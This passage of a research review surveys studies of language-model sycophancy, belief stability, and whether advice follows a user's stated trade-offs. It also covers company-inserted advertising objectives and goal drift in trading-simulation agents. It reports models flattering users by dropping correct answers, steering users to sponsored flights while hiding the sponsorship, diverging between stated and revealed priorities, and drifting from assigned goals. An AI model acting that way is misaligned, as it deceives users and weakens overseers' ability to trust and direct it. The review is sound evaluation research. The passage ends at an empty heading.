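Nee and colleagues used SycoBench-600, a set of 600 questions with four options each. When a model answered correctly, the user replied in three separate conversations. In one the user expressed doubt, in another the user claimed that an expert or textbook disagreed, and in the third the user proposed a specific wrong option. When the model answered incorrectly, the user proposed the correct option. The study reanalysed published results for seven models and added new tests of three small ones. The table covers eight of the ten, all released in 2024 or 2025.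 All figures are percentages except selectivity, which is in percentage points, and the last column is one of the study's figures divided by another.

| Model | Correct answers abandoned after a wrong suggestion | Wrong answers corrected after a correct suggestion | Selectivity | Correct answers that survived all three kinds of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 79.9 | 71.6 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4 | 82.2 | 62.8 | 62 |
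| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 | 59.0 | 54.3 | 86 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6 | 99.8 | 52.2 | 39 |
| Qwen3 4B | 24.9 | 70.5 | 45.6 | 70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9 | 31.6 | 27.7 | 38 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9 | 35.8 | −14.1 | 25 |

*Selectivity* is the second column minus the first. It is high when a model yields to correct suggestions and resists wrong ones, and zero when both kinds succeed equally often. SmolLM3 corrected every mistake the user pointed out but also abandoned every correct answer, so it would score very well on a test that measured only openness to correction. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B have fairly similar averages across the first two columns (48 and 43 percent), but Qwen3's changes mostly improved its answers, while Gemma abandoned correct answers more readily than it fixed wrong ones.

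Selectivity alone can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku have nearly the same score, but Gemini rarely changed a correct answer and missed many corrections, while Haiku accepted almost every correction and abandoned nearly half of its correct answers. Which is better depends on how often the user is right and how much each kind of error costs. A specialist checking a draft would probably prefer Haiku's pattern, and a worried patient who has read something alarming online would be safer with Gemini's. (Gemini's selectivity is also imprecise, because it began with a wrong answer in only 78 conversations.)

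The score is harder to interpret because the two rates come from different questions. The users proposed correct options only after wrong answers, and wrong options only after correct ones. Models are usually less confident in the answers they get wrong, so a model that changed its answer whenever it was unsure would have positive selectivity without recognising that a suggestion was correct. That behaviour would still be useful. Researchers could test whether a model also recognises correct suggestions by responding to the same wrong answer with the correct option in one conversation and a different wrong option in another.

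Selectivity also doesn't measure how an assistant responds to doubt or appeals to authority. GPT-4o mini kept 96 percent of its correct answers when the user proposed a wrong option, but only 38 percent withstood all three kinds of pressure. Nearly all of the difference must come from cases where the user said only that the answer might be wrong or that an expert disagreed. A test that used only specific wrong suggestions would have missed these changed answers, which correspond to the "are you sure?" row of the table in the first section.

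The most effective kind of pressure differed among the three small models. Based on the differences Nee and colleagues report, Gemma 3 4B abandoned about 33 percent of its correct answers when the user expressed doubt, 50 percent when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 70 percent when the user appealed to authority. Qwen3 4B abandoned only about 9 percent after either doubt or an appeal to authority, but 25 percent after a wrong suggestion. Phrasing also affected whether models changed their answers. When the user proposed the correct option in three different phrasings, Gemma made the same decision to change or keep its answer in all three for only 8 percent of questions.

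### How much weight opposing advice gets

A suggestion from a user of unknown expertise is weak evidence, and it is hard to say exactly how far it should move an answer. A team at Google DeepMind and University College London avoided this problem by stating how reliable the advice was. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, in four steps:

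1. The model chose between two possible latitudes for a city. The team recorded the probability it gave to its choice, adjusted to match how often such choices were correct, as its confidence.
2. A second prompt repeated the question and reported the answer of another language model, which agreed, disagreed or had its answer blanked out. The prompt also stated this adviser's accuracy, between 50 and 100 percent. The adviser did not exist.
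3. The second prompt either showed the model its own first answer or replaced it with "xx".
4. The model gave a final answer, and the team again recorded its confidence in its first choice.

Under Bayes' rule, disagreement from an adviser who is right with probability a multiplies the odds that the model's first answer is correct by (1 − a) / a. A model with a confidence of 0.80 has odds of 4. If the adviser is right 60 percent of the time, disagreement lowers those odds to about 2.7, a probability of 0.73, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

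| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Gemma 3 12B usually switched if confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

These figures are for cases where the prompt hid the model's first answer. The first row is the clearest example of unwarranted change, because an adviser who is right half the time on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would, while agreeing advice moved it 1.095 times as far.

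Some of the switching was random. Gemma changed its answer in about 12 percent of cases even when the prompt contained neither advice nor its first answer, and it did so more often when its confidence had been low. The 12 percent figure is implied by the study's other averages.

Showing the model its own answer had the opposite effect. Opposing advice changed the answer 39 percent of the time when it was visible, compared with 85 percent when it was hidden. In an easier task, where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, Kumaran and colleagues replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed that answer far more often than it changed its own, so simple copying does not explain the effect. The effect also disappeared in the latitude task when the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different language model. The model seems to give extra weight to an answer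 that the conversation presents as its own, which fits Jeripity Venkata's finding that models adopt a false document less often after answering the question themselves.

Gemma gave too much weight both to opposing advice and to its own answer when it was shown them, and these two errors partly cancelled out. Compared with what Bayes' rule requires, its average confidence in its first choice was 0.30 too low when it was shown opposing advice but not its answer, and 0.21 too high when it was shown its answer but no advice. When it was shown both, as in an ordinary conversation, its average confidence was only 0.09 too high.

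GPT-4o made both errors. The team found that o1-preview also tended to stick with visible answers, but could not measure that model's confidence. The questions all had two options and a definite answer, and the team expects conversations with free-form answers to need separate tests.

### Whose view it is

Newer models seem less likely to favor an answer just because a prompt says it is theirs. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested eight models on 78 moral dilemmas, using a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). They took a position the model had not preferred, attributed it to the model itself, the user or another AI, and checked whether the model now preferred it to its original position.

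GPT-4o adopted a position 91 percent of the time when the prompt falsely called it the model's own previous answer, 44 percent when the prompt attributed it to the user, and 17 percent when the prompt attributed it to another AI. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 80, 61 and 49 percent. Newer models adopted the position less often when told it was their own previous answer, with rates of 12 percent for GPT-5.4, 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 42 percent for Qwen-3.7-Max. The difference between attributing the position to the model and attributing it to another AI also shrank, to 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 27 for Qwen-3.7-Max.

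In a follow-up on 20 dilemmas, removing the word "your" from the sentence about the previous answer cut the rate at which GPT-4o adopted the planted position from 81 to 13 percent. After a model had adopted a planted position, a counterargument for its original view did not always change it back. Between 26 and 47 percent of adopted positions survived the counterargument in seven of the models, and 86 percent did in Qwen 2.5.

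Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, so these results can't show that any particular change was a mistake. An adviser even has a good reason to move towards the user's position, because the user's values help determine what the advice should achieve. An invented record of the adviser's own past opinion is a much worse reason to change, yet it influenced GPT-4o and DeepSeek more than the user's position did.

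Wang and Koch also varied how far an opposing view was from the model's own. The models moved readily towards views within about two steps on the scale and much less towards distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never moved to a position four or more steps away in 157 trials. Some of the movement may have been reasonable because the views came with arguments, but distance alone is a poor guide to whether an argument is good. Three of the four models tested on just 17 factual questions showed no reliable effect of distance, and Qwen-3.7-Max did not move at all.

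In a third experiment, a model discussed each dilemma with three copies of itself that argued for assigned positions. Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed. The five more capable models tested kept their position when two of the three copies disagreed, though some gave way when all three did. Even unanimous copies provide little independent evidence, since they are likely to make the same mistakes. Different models also share errors. Nee and colleagues estimate that their seven published models are equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. The same objection from several assistants is therefore weaker evidence than the number of assistants suggests.

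### Which beliefs give way

Two answers can have the same probability but differ in how easily a challenge dislodges them. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, try to measure this difference before anyone challenges the model. They treat a statement as a belief if the model's internal activity classifies it as true. They then suppose, one at a time, every other statement in the same subject area that the model does not reject, and ask whether the belief would remain probable enough. For a belief P, its *graded stability* is

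(number of suppositions x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (total number of suppositions),

where Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.80 to each of two claims about medicines, and the threshold is 0.60. Under five suppositions, the first claim's probabilities are 0.82, 0.79, 0.75, 0.81 and 0.66. All five are above the threshold, so its stability is 1. The second claim's probabilities are 0.78, 0.55, 0.70, 0.48 and 0.64. Only three of the five are above the threshold, so its stability is 0.6. Asking the model how sure it is of each claim would not reveal this difference, because it would answer 0.80 both times.

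Dies and colleagues trained a separate classifier, called a probe, to estimate these probabilities from a model's internal activity as it processed sentences of the form "Given x, P". They did not ask the models for the probabilities. They applied the probe to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, released between February 2024 and March 2025. Average stability was typically 0.88 for statements about which country a city is in and 0.71 for statements about what a drug treats. The probability of a belief on its own accounted for less than half of the variation in stability.

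To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the team paired beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability. A simulated user then disagreed with the model three times about each belief. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, but the typical difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge. The 95 percent confidence interval excluded zero in the expected direction in just 11 combinations, and in the opposite direction in one. The measure counts movement in either direction, so it does not measure how often the models reversed their answers.

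This relationship is weak but fairly consistent. It might help researchers choose which medical claims to test most thoroughly, but a clinic could not use it to predict whether an assistant will keep a particular recommendation when someone argues against it. High stability is also not always desirable, because a false belief can be very stable.

### Does training against yielding cause inertia?

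Developers can train models to resist unfounded objections, but those models may also resist justified ones. If every objection in the training examples is mistaken, a model can earn the full reward by never changing its answer. It would then keep its advice when a user merely asks "are you sure?", but it could also ignore a laboratory result that should reverse that advice.

A model can resist wrong suggestions and still accept correct ones. GPT-4o was about as hard to mislead as GPT-4o mini but much easier to correct. Both models, along with Gemini 2.5 Flash, abandoned fewer than 9 percent of their correct answers after a wrong suggestion, but GPT-4o accepted 80 percent of correct suggestions, compared with 59 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 32 percent for GPT-4o mini.

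Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma responded too strongly to opposing advice and also favored its own earlier answer. The first error partly offset the second, so training that removed only the first would probably leave a model that changes its advice too rarely. The team suspects that training on human preferences contributes to the first error, but did not compare models with and without that training.

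Evidence from newer models is mixed. Those in *Beyond Sycophancy* were less swayed by false claims about their previous answers but still moved towards nearby opposing views, which one would not expect from general inertia. Wang and Koch note that this fits efforts to reduce sycophancy, but the newer models are also more capable and differ in many other ways. In the puzzles by Sadhu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 nearly always kept its conclusion after a new fact had defeated that conclusion. This is a clear case of inertia in a recent model, but the experiment does not identify the cause.

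Dies and colleagues come closer to a before-and-after comparison by comparing models trained only to predict text with versions further trained to follow instructions. The further-trained versions usually showed greater belief stability. However, the effect varied by model and subject, and this training has many aims besides resistance to pressure.

A direct test would train a model to yield less and compare it with the original on the same cases, which would need to include justified corrections and new test results as well as empty objections. The training would have improved the model's judgement if it kept more of its correct answers and still accepted as many corrections. If it also accepted fewer corrections, the training would have reduced sycophancy but made the model less willing to change its advice when it should.

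## Does the advice follow the trade-offs a user states?

A user can supply new facts, such as a laboratory result, but she can also change the objective, for example by saying that she fears a missed illness much more than an unnecessary treatment. An assistant can say it understands and then give her the same advice it would have given anyone else. To find out whether her statement affected the advice, researchers have to work out what priorities the advice implies.

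### Inferring an objective from choices

An adviser's *revealed preference* is the weighting of outcomes that best explains its choices, whatever it says about its priorities. Yamin and colleagues asked each model for probabilities and decisions in separate queries, then inferred its revealed preference from the answers. The decision query asked whether the model could decide, and which way it would decide if it had to. A "no" to the first question counted as deferring.

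The team then used the probabilities a model had stated to estimate the costs under which its decisions across many patients were most likely. Saying "yes" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_FP, the same as treating in the threshold formula, and saying "no" has an expected cost of p × c_FN, the same as waiting. Deferring costs c_defer whether or not the patient is ill.

A perfectly consistent adviser would always choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Real choices are less regular, so the team used the logit rule, a standard tool in economics that makes cheaper options more likely but not certain:

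probability of choosing an option = exp(−its expected cost) / (the sum of exp(−expected cost) over all three options).

Suppose the losses are 5 for a false alarm, 20 for a missed case and 2.5 for deferring. For a patient with a 0.30 probability of disease, the expected losses are 3.5 for "yes", 6 for "no" and 2.5 for deferring. The rule then predicts that the model will defer 72 percent of the time, say "yes" 26 percent and say "no" 2 percent. Dividing all three losses by five keeps the options in the same order but makes the choice more random, and predicted deferral falls to 43 percent. Weak preferences and noisy choices look the same in the data, so only the ratios between the losses are meaningful. Relative to a false alarm, a missed case counts four times as much and deferring counts half as much.

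### What models report about their priorities

Yamin and colleagues also took the simpler approach of asking models how they weigh the errors, once for each type of diagnosis in general and again for particular patients. They used four tasks: detecting structural heart disease from heart recordings, detecting diabetes from health records, and diagnosing fever and crying in children using probability models that clinicians had specified. For each set of error weights, they calculated the best decision for every patient given the AI model's own probability, then counted how often the AI model had made that decision.

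| Model | Costs it reported in general (%) | Costs it reported for the patient (%) | Costs inferred from its decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2 | 28.0 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0 | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2 | 32.4 | 73.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8 | 60.4 | 61.3 |

At minimal reasoning, the weights that GPT-5 reported for missed cases and false alarms predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three options at random, which would match a third of the time. The models' reported weights for missed cases, relative to false alarms, were generally higher than their decisions implied.

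The inferred costs had an advantage because the team chose them to fit the same decisions. They can also score well when a model defers on almost every patient, as happened in some tasks, because a deferral cost near zero predicts nearly all of those decisions. This probably explains the result for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning on the diabetes task, where the inferred costs matched 98.6 percent of its decisions and the reported costs matched none. An 82 percent match therefore doesn't show that the model was carefully balancing the errors.

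The wording of the decision prompt may also explain some of the gap. It defined "yes" as meaning that the patient was *likely* to have the condition. A model that took this literally would say "yes" whenever the probability was above 0.50, even if it would give missed cases more weight than false alarms when recommending a treatment. A 0.50 threshold implies that the two errors are equally bad. A prompt that asked whether to treat would test advice better.

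In the earlier *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) also found that models' general statements were a poor guide to their choices. They asked models which of two principles they favoured, then gave them concrete choices. The probability of following a given principle differed between the general questions and the concrete choices by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded. Part of the gap came from differences in what was asked rather than from inconsistency. For example, one general question asked whether *people* value looks over money in a partner, while the matching choice told the model that it was a man called Peter and asked which of two women he liked.

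### Telling a model what each error costs

To test whether models follow stated priorities, Yamin and colleagues changed the decision prompt to include explicit costs for false alarms, missed cases and deferral, then inferred the costs again from the new decisions. They measured how far each cost ratio had moved towards its target on a logarithmic scale. For example, if a model normally treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm and the user says they are equally bad, a move to a ratio of two is halfway. They counted a move of 80 to 120 percent of the distance as on target.

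The ratios usually moved in the right direction. GPT-5 at high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target, GPT-5 at minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, and Llama 4 Scout was the most likely to overshoot. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5 percent of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 25 percent at minimal reasoning. They did so most often for DeepSeek R1. Reversals were more common for the ratio of missed cases to false alarms than for the deferral penalty, which is unfortunate because the first ratio determines the threshold between treating and waiting.

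A model that adjusts only partly to the user's trade-off can still give some patients the right advice. If it lowers its ratio from four to two, its threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.33, although the user's equal weighting requires 0.50. It would then correctly advise waiting instead of treatment for a patient with a 0.30 probability of disease. It would still advise treatment for a patient at 0.40, which is inertia, and nothing in the reply would show that the adjustment was only partial.

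The team also examined why the decisions improved less than they should have. They predicted how much each model's losses would fall if it fully adopted the stated costs, and this prediction had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual reduction. When they instead used the costs each model seemed to have adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. This suggests that the main problem was incomplete adoption of the user's costs rather than erratic choices. But the second prediction is partly circular, because the team inferred the adopted costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting.

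### Facts and objectives leak into each other

A better probability estimate should not change how heavily an adviser weighs different errors. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding a reference probability, calculated from patient data or the clinicians' models, to the decision prompt. They predicted how much this would help if each model kept its usual weighting of errors. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. When they allowed the weighting to change as well, the correlation was 0.75.

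The models had become more decisive, as if the penalty for deferring had risen relative to the penalty for an error. If the penalties are 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed case and 0.5 for deferring, a consistent adviser defers on every patient whose probability is between 0.125 and 0.50. Raising the penalty for deferring to 0.75 shrinks that range to between about 0.19 and 0.25. The patient at 0.30 then gets a "yes" instead of a deferral, although neither her condition nor her wishes have changed.

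The most telling version of this experiment gave each model its own earlier estimate. That estimate added no information about the patient, but seeing it also changed the implied costs and made the models more decisive. Consistency with a single set of costs rose from 74.6 to 100 percent for GPT-5 at high reasoning, and from 61.3 to 85.0 percent for Llama.

The prompt's wording could explain this without any change in the models' values. The prompt gave a probability that "has been estimated", without specifying by whom, so a model could have treated it as a second opinion. A model could also have read "Can you make a decision?" as asking whether there was enough information, and having a number makes "yes" a more natural answer to that question. Whatever the explanation, a hospital that adds a risk score to its assistant's prompt could cause the assistant to refer fewer patients to a doctor,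 even when the score agrees with what the assistant would have estimated without it.

Stated objectives can also change a model's probability estimates. When the team asked the same model for the same probability twice, the answers typically differed by about 0.1. When only one of the two prompts mentioned how bad each kind of error would be, the difference was 0.11 for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 0.14 for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning, 0.16 for DeepSeek R1 and 0.22 for Llama. The difference for GPT-5 at high reasoning is barely more than the usual variation, but Llama's is about twice as large. A patient who tells such an assistant that she dreads a missed diagnosis may receive a different estimate of the probability that she is ill.

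*Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth* reports a similar problem in finance. Models rated the sentiment of texts and the competition that companies faced, which should not depend on how the ratings would be used. When the prompt revealed that the ratings would help predict stock returns or earnings, the models shifted them towards that goal. The shifted ratings improved predictions for the period covered by the models' training data but not for later periods, so the models had not become better at forecasting.

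A developer could avoid both leaks by having the assistant estimate the probability without seeing the user's costs, then using a few lines of ordinary code to apply the threshold those costs imply. The advice would follow the stated trade-off exactly, but its quality would depend entirely on the probability estimate, and even recent models often give poorly calibrated ones.

These results may not fully apply to current assistants, because all of the models date from 2025 and newer ones may follow stated costs more closely. The method also assumes that the probabilities a model states are close to those it uses when deciding. Adding enough random noise to shift the stated probabilities by about 10 percent changed the typical inferred ratio by at most 2.5 percent under the ordinary prompt. This check addresses random error, but it can't rule out that a model states one probability and consistently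 acts on another.

### Preferences described in words

Users are more likely to write that they would "rather be safe" or "don't mind paying a bit extra for a quiet room" than that a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. The assistant must turn such statements into a trade-off. Some systems ask a language model to put numbers on these preferences and then search for the best option, which works only if the numbers are consistent with one another.

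In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge a person's preferences consistently. They gave models a short description of what someone wants and asked two kinds of question. In the first, the model estimated the most this person would pay for an item. In the second, it saw two items with their prices and estimated how much the second price would have to change before the person had no preference between them.

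Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for flight A and $450 for flight B. If A costs $400 and B costs $300, the traveller gains $100 from buying A and $150 from buying B, so B is the better buy and its price could rise by $50 before the two were equal. If the model is asked what change in B's price would make them equal and answers that B would have to become $20 cheaper, this implies that A is better, which contradicts its estimates. In general, if U is an item's value and p is its price, the increase in B's price that makes the two equal should be (U_B − p_B) − (U_A − p_A).

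The team asked six models 300 such questions about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, 15 times each, and averaged the answers. They then searched for the dollar values that best fitted all the averages, without assuming which features of an item matter. The table shows the typical remaining error as a percentage of the items' prices. The last column gives the number of pairs, out of 48, for which the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite items.

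| Model | Flights (%) | Apartments (%) | Hotels (%) | Pairs with opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 1.6 | 19.9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1 | 2.0 | 18.9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9 | 6.1 | 36.0 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0 | 2.8 | 44.9 | 1 |

No model's answers fitted a single set of values. Ford and colleagues analysed nine groups of questions for each model and found statistically clear inconsistency in all nine groups for five models, and in four groups for Qwen. Qwen's count may be lower simply because its answers varied more between repetitions, which makes inconsistency harder to establish. It had the largest errors for flights and hotels, so it is probably no more consistent than the other models.

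The errors were small for flights and apartments, and clear reversals were uncommon everywhere. An assistant that relied on these numbers would usually recommend the same item whichever form the question took, but for Claude Opus 4.8 the form determined the choice in one pair out of eight. The errors were much larger for hotels, but the hotel questions were designed differently, so the domains can't be compared fairly.

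Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. People also give inconsistent answers about what they would pay, so the models may be no worse than the users they stand in for. The test also assumes that an item's value to someone doesn't depend on how much money they have left, which is false for a person on a tight budget. Even a consistent model could assign values that the user would reject. When a choice is close, an assistant would do better to show the user the two options and ask than to calculate an answer from invented prices.

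### When the company's objective differs from the user's

So far in this section, the objective has come only from the user. The company that deploys an assistant can add another in its standing instructions. Advertising now gives companies more reason to do so, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The instructions encouraged the assistant to favour airlines that paid the company a commission, but did not require it to. When the user asked for a recommendation, the assistant had to choose between a cheaper flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

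In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight that was not sponsored. Most models often brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. The team used GPT-4o to check whether the reply disclosed the sponsorship. The ranges in the table cover richer and poorer users and, where tested, different levels of reasoning.

| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight (%) | Did not disclose the sponsorship when raising a sponsored alternative (%) |
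|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83 | 35–38 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 70 | 61–76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50 | 81–99 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37 | 65–74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28 | 95–100 |

Favouring the sponsor and hiding the sponsorship were separate problems. Of these five models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely to recommend the sponsored flight and the least likely to disclose the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast was the most likely to do both. It also described the sponsored flight more favourably in over 90 percent of the replies that mentioned it, which Claude almost never did. Across all the models, 65 percent of the replies that raised a sponsored alternative omitted the sponsorship, and 21 percent omitted the price. The team detected no false statements about the flights.

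Wu and colleagues also fitted weights to the choices, much as Yamin and colleagues did for diagnosis. They varied the user's wealth, w, and the commission rate, r, and modelled the log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight as

α + β × (cheaper price − sponsored price) / w + γ × r × sponsored price.

Here α is the model's general leaning towards the sponsored flight, β is the weight on the user's extra expense as a share of their wealth, and γ is the weight on the company's commission. Most models had a moderate to high α and responded to the user's expense, but responded less consistently to the size of the commission. A general hint to favour sponsors seems to have influenced them more than the aim of maximising the company's income.

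Richer users got the sponsored recommendation 64 percent of the time on average, compared with 49 percent for poorer users. The formula predicts some difference, because an extra $700 matters less to someone with more money. But under the formula, the more expensive flight is never better for the user, however rich they are.

### Is this just following instructions?

A travel blogger objects in View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights Over $500 Fares* that the models only did what their instructions suggested, so their choices are not evidence that commercial chatbots steer users. The blogger adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, since a wealthy traveller may prefer to pay more for a better airline.

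The first point is fair, since these experiments test how models resolve a conflict and don't measure how often real companies create one. The second is weaker because the team picked the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so a preference for better airlines can't explain why models favoured the sponsored flight on average.

Wu and colleagues also gave the models new instructions to put the customer first, which the models should have obeyed if they were only following instructions. Most models then recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many did not stop. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it much *more* often under nearly all of the new instructions, frequently above 90 percent of the time even when told to consider only the customer's interests. A company therefore can't assume that telling its assistant to serve customers will be enough.

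Users can also reduce sponsored recommendations by first asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Without any countermeasure, the open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9 percent of the time and the two OpenAI models 53.0 percent. When the user asked for the table first, the rates fell to 1.0 percent and zero. Some of the drop could come from replies that gave a table and no recommendation, but those would also leave the user better informed. The companies' instructions were mild, however, and a company that told its assistant never to produce such a table might get a different result.

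A table is less useful when the user doesn't know what to compare. Both teams instructed an assistant to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit, and tested it with a user in financial distress. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned these lenders at most 1 percent of the time, but the other models that Wu and colleagues report mentioned them in at least 60 percent of replies. In the repeat by Maier and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mentioned them in all 200 replies, and the open models in 96 percent. Maier and colleagues counted any reply that named a lender or this type of loan, which would include warnings. From a check of 30 replies, they estimated that this inflated the figure by less than 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to rule out an error several times that size.

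The disclosure figures also depend on which text the judge model reads. When Maier and colleagues first repeated that experiment, only 3 percent of replies seemed to hide the sponsorship, because the judge was also reading the assistant's private reasoning, where the word "sponsoring" appeared. After they limited the judge to the text the user would see, the average rose to about 70 percent, close to the original study's.

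### Objectives nobody stated

An assistant can favour a company without being told to. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents wrote software that calls a language model. Claude chose the toolkit of its developer, Anthropic, more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex nearly always chose OpenAI's. When the prompt said the other company's product was the better option, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not.

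Familiarity could explain the original choices, since a developer may train its model on many examples that use its own toolkit. It explains less well why Claude kept its choice after the prompt had named a better option. Whether the cause was a preference for Anthropic or habit, the user got a recommendation that did not adjust to the prompt.

A company can also influence advice through the facts it supplies. In *The Illusion of Choice*, an assistant searched documents that included planted falsehoods and had instructions to reframe what it found. People who relied on it made the right decision up to 50 percentage points less often, and AI agents acting on a user's behalf did so up to 28 points less often. Stating priorities clearly does not protect users from this, because the assistant can apply those priorities faithfully to false information.

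Ordinary quality checks may miss advice that serves a company's objective over the user's. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a chatbot to serve advertisements lowered its scores by only about 2 percent on certain benchmarks. A more sensitive check would give the assistant the same cases with and without the company's instructions and infer from its advice how heavily it weighs each kind of error. If a health insurer's assistant gave much less weight to missed illnesses when it had the insurer's instructions, the difference would show whose objective the advice was serving, even if every reply sounded reasonable.

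## What happens when the goal changes partway through a task?

People increasingly use assistants as agents, which take many actions in a row, such as placing trades or filling in web forms. The objective can change before an agent has finished. Suppose a woman asks one to find the cheapest flight from Los Angeles to Boston, and halfway through she adds that she will only fly nonstop. The agent should limit its search to nonstop flights, because she decides what the trip is for. But it should keep looking for the cheapest flight even if an airline's website urges travellers to put comfort before price, or if its own last twenty steps were spent comparing legroom.

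Someone entitled to set an agent's objective can change it simply by deciding to, whereas a new fact needs evidence no matter who reports it. *Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its objective without such a decision. An agent that never changed its goal would avoid drift, but it would also ignore the woman's request for a nonstop flight.

### Drift in a trading simulation

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage the portfolio of a fictional company, Apex Capital. Each agent had standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, it received new prices and could buy and sell stocks, each of which served only one of the two goals. Over 30 quarters, it also received news articles and stakeholder emails arguing for the goal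 it had not been given, but none directly instructed it to switch.

The team compared each run with a baseline run that had no such pressure. The drift score is the share of the budget that went to the right stocks in the baseline, minus the same share in the test run. If the shares are 80 and 60 percent, the score is 0.2. The team recorded negative differences as zero before averaging over 20 runs, so random variation alone would produce a small positive score.

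The scores were much too large for that to explain. With a plain statement of the goal, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable of the four models, drifted more from the profit goal than Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Drift fell sharply in all four when the instructions added that the stated goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

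Some of the drift under the plain instructions may have been reasonable. A human fund manager who kept receiving complaints from stakeholders might conclude that the company's priorities had changed, or at least ask whether they had. The stricter instructions rule out that interpretation, so drift under them is more clearly a fault.

### Returning to the original goal

In another version, the agent's goal was low emissions, but its instructions told it to maximise profit first, until the fund met a target such as a certain size. The agent had to check for itself whether the fund had met the target, then switch to pursuing low emissions. Because the instructions authorised this switch from the start, continuing to maximise profit after the fund met the target counts as inertia.

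All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought too few of the right stocks in 240 runs, some with a profit phase of 64 quarters and over 90,000 tokens.

Agents were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones correctly. Arike and colleagues scored the failure to undo old decisions separately, as the share of the final portfolio still in profit-serving stocks minus the share in the baseline. These scores were consistently higher than those for new purchases. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, mostly bought low-emission stocks after the switch, but it kept more of its old holdings the longer the profit phase had lasted, even though the instructions explicitly told it to sell them.

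### Why a long history encourages repetition

A long profit phase could cause drift because the original instructions are far back in the text, or because the agent imitates its own past behaviour. To test the first explanation, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one meaningless token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of it.

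To test the role of imitation, the team kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies and trades with random strings. Drift rose with the number of nonsense replies, and the models most affected tended to be those that had drifted most in the original experiment. However, most of those correlations were not statistically significant, and the team calls the evidence only suggestive. Also, a model that copies nonsense scores badly because it stops trading properly, not because it has adopted a rival goal. The experiment therefore shows that models imitate a long history, but not how much of the original drift came from imitation.

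### Inheriting drift from another agent

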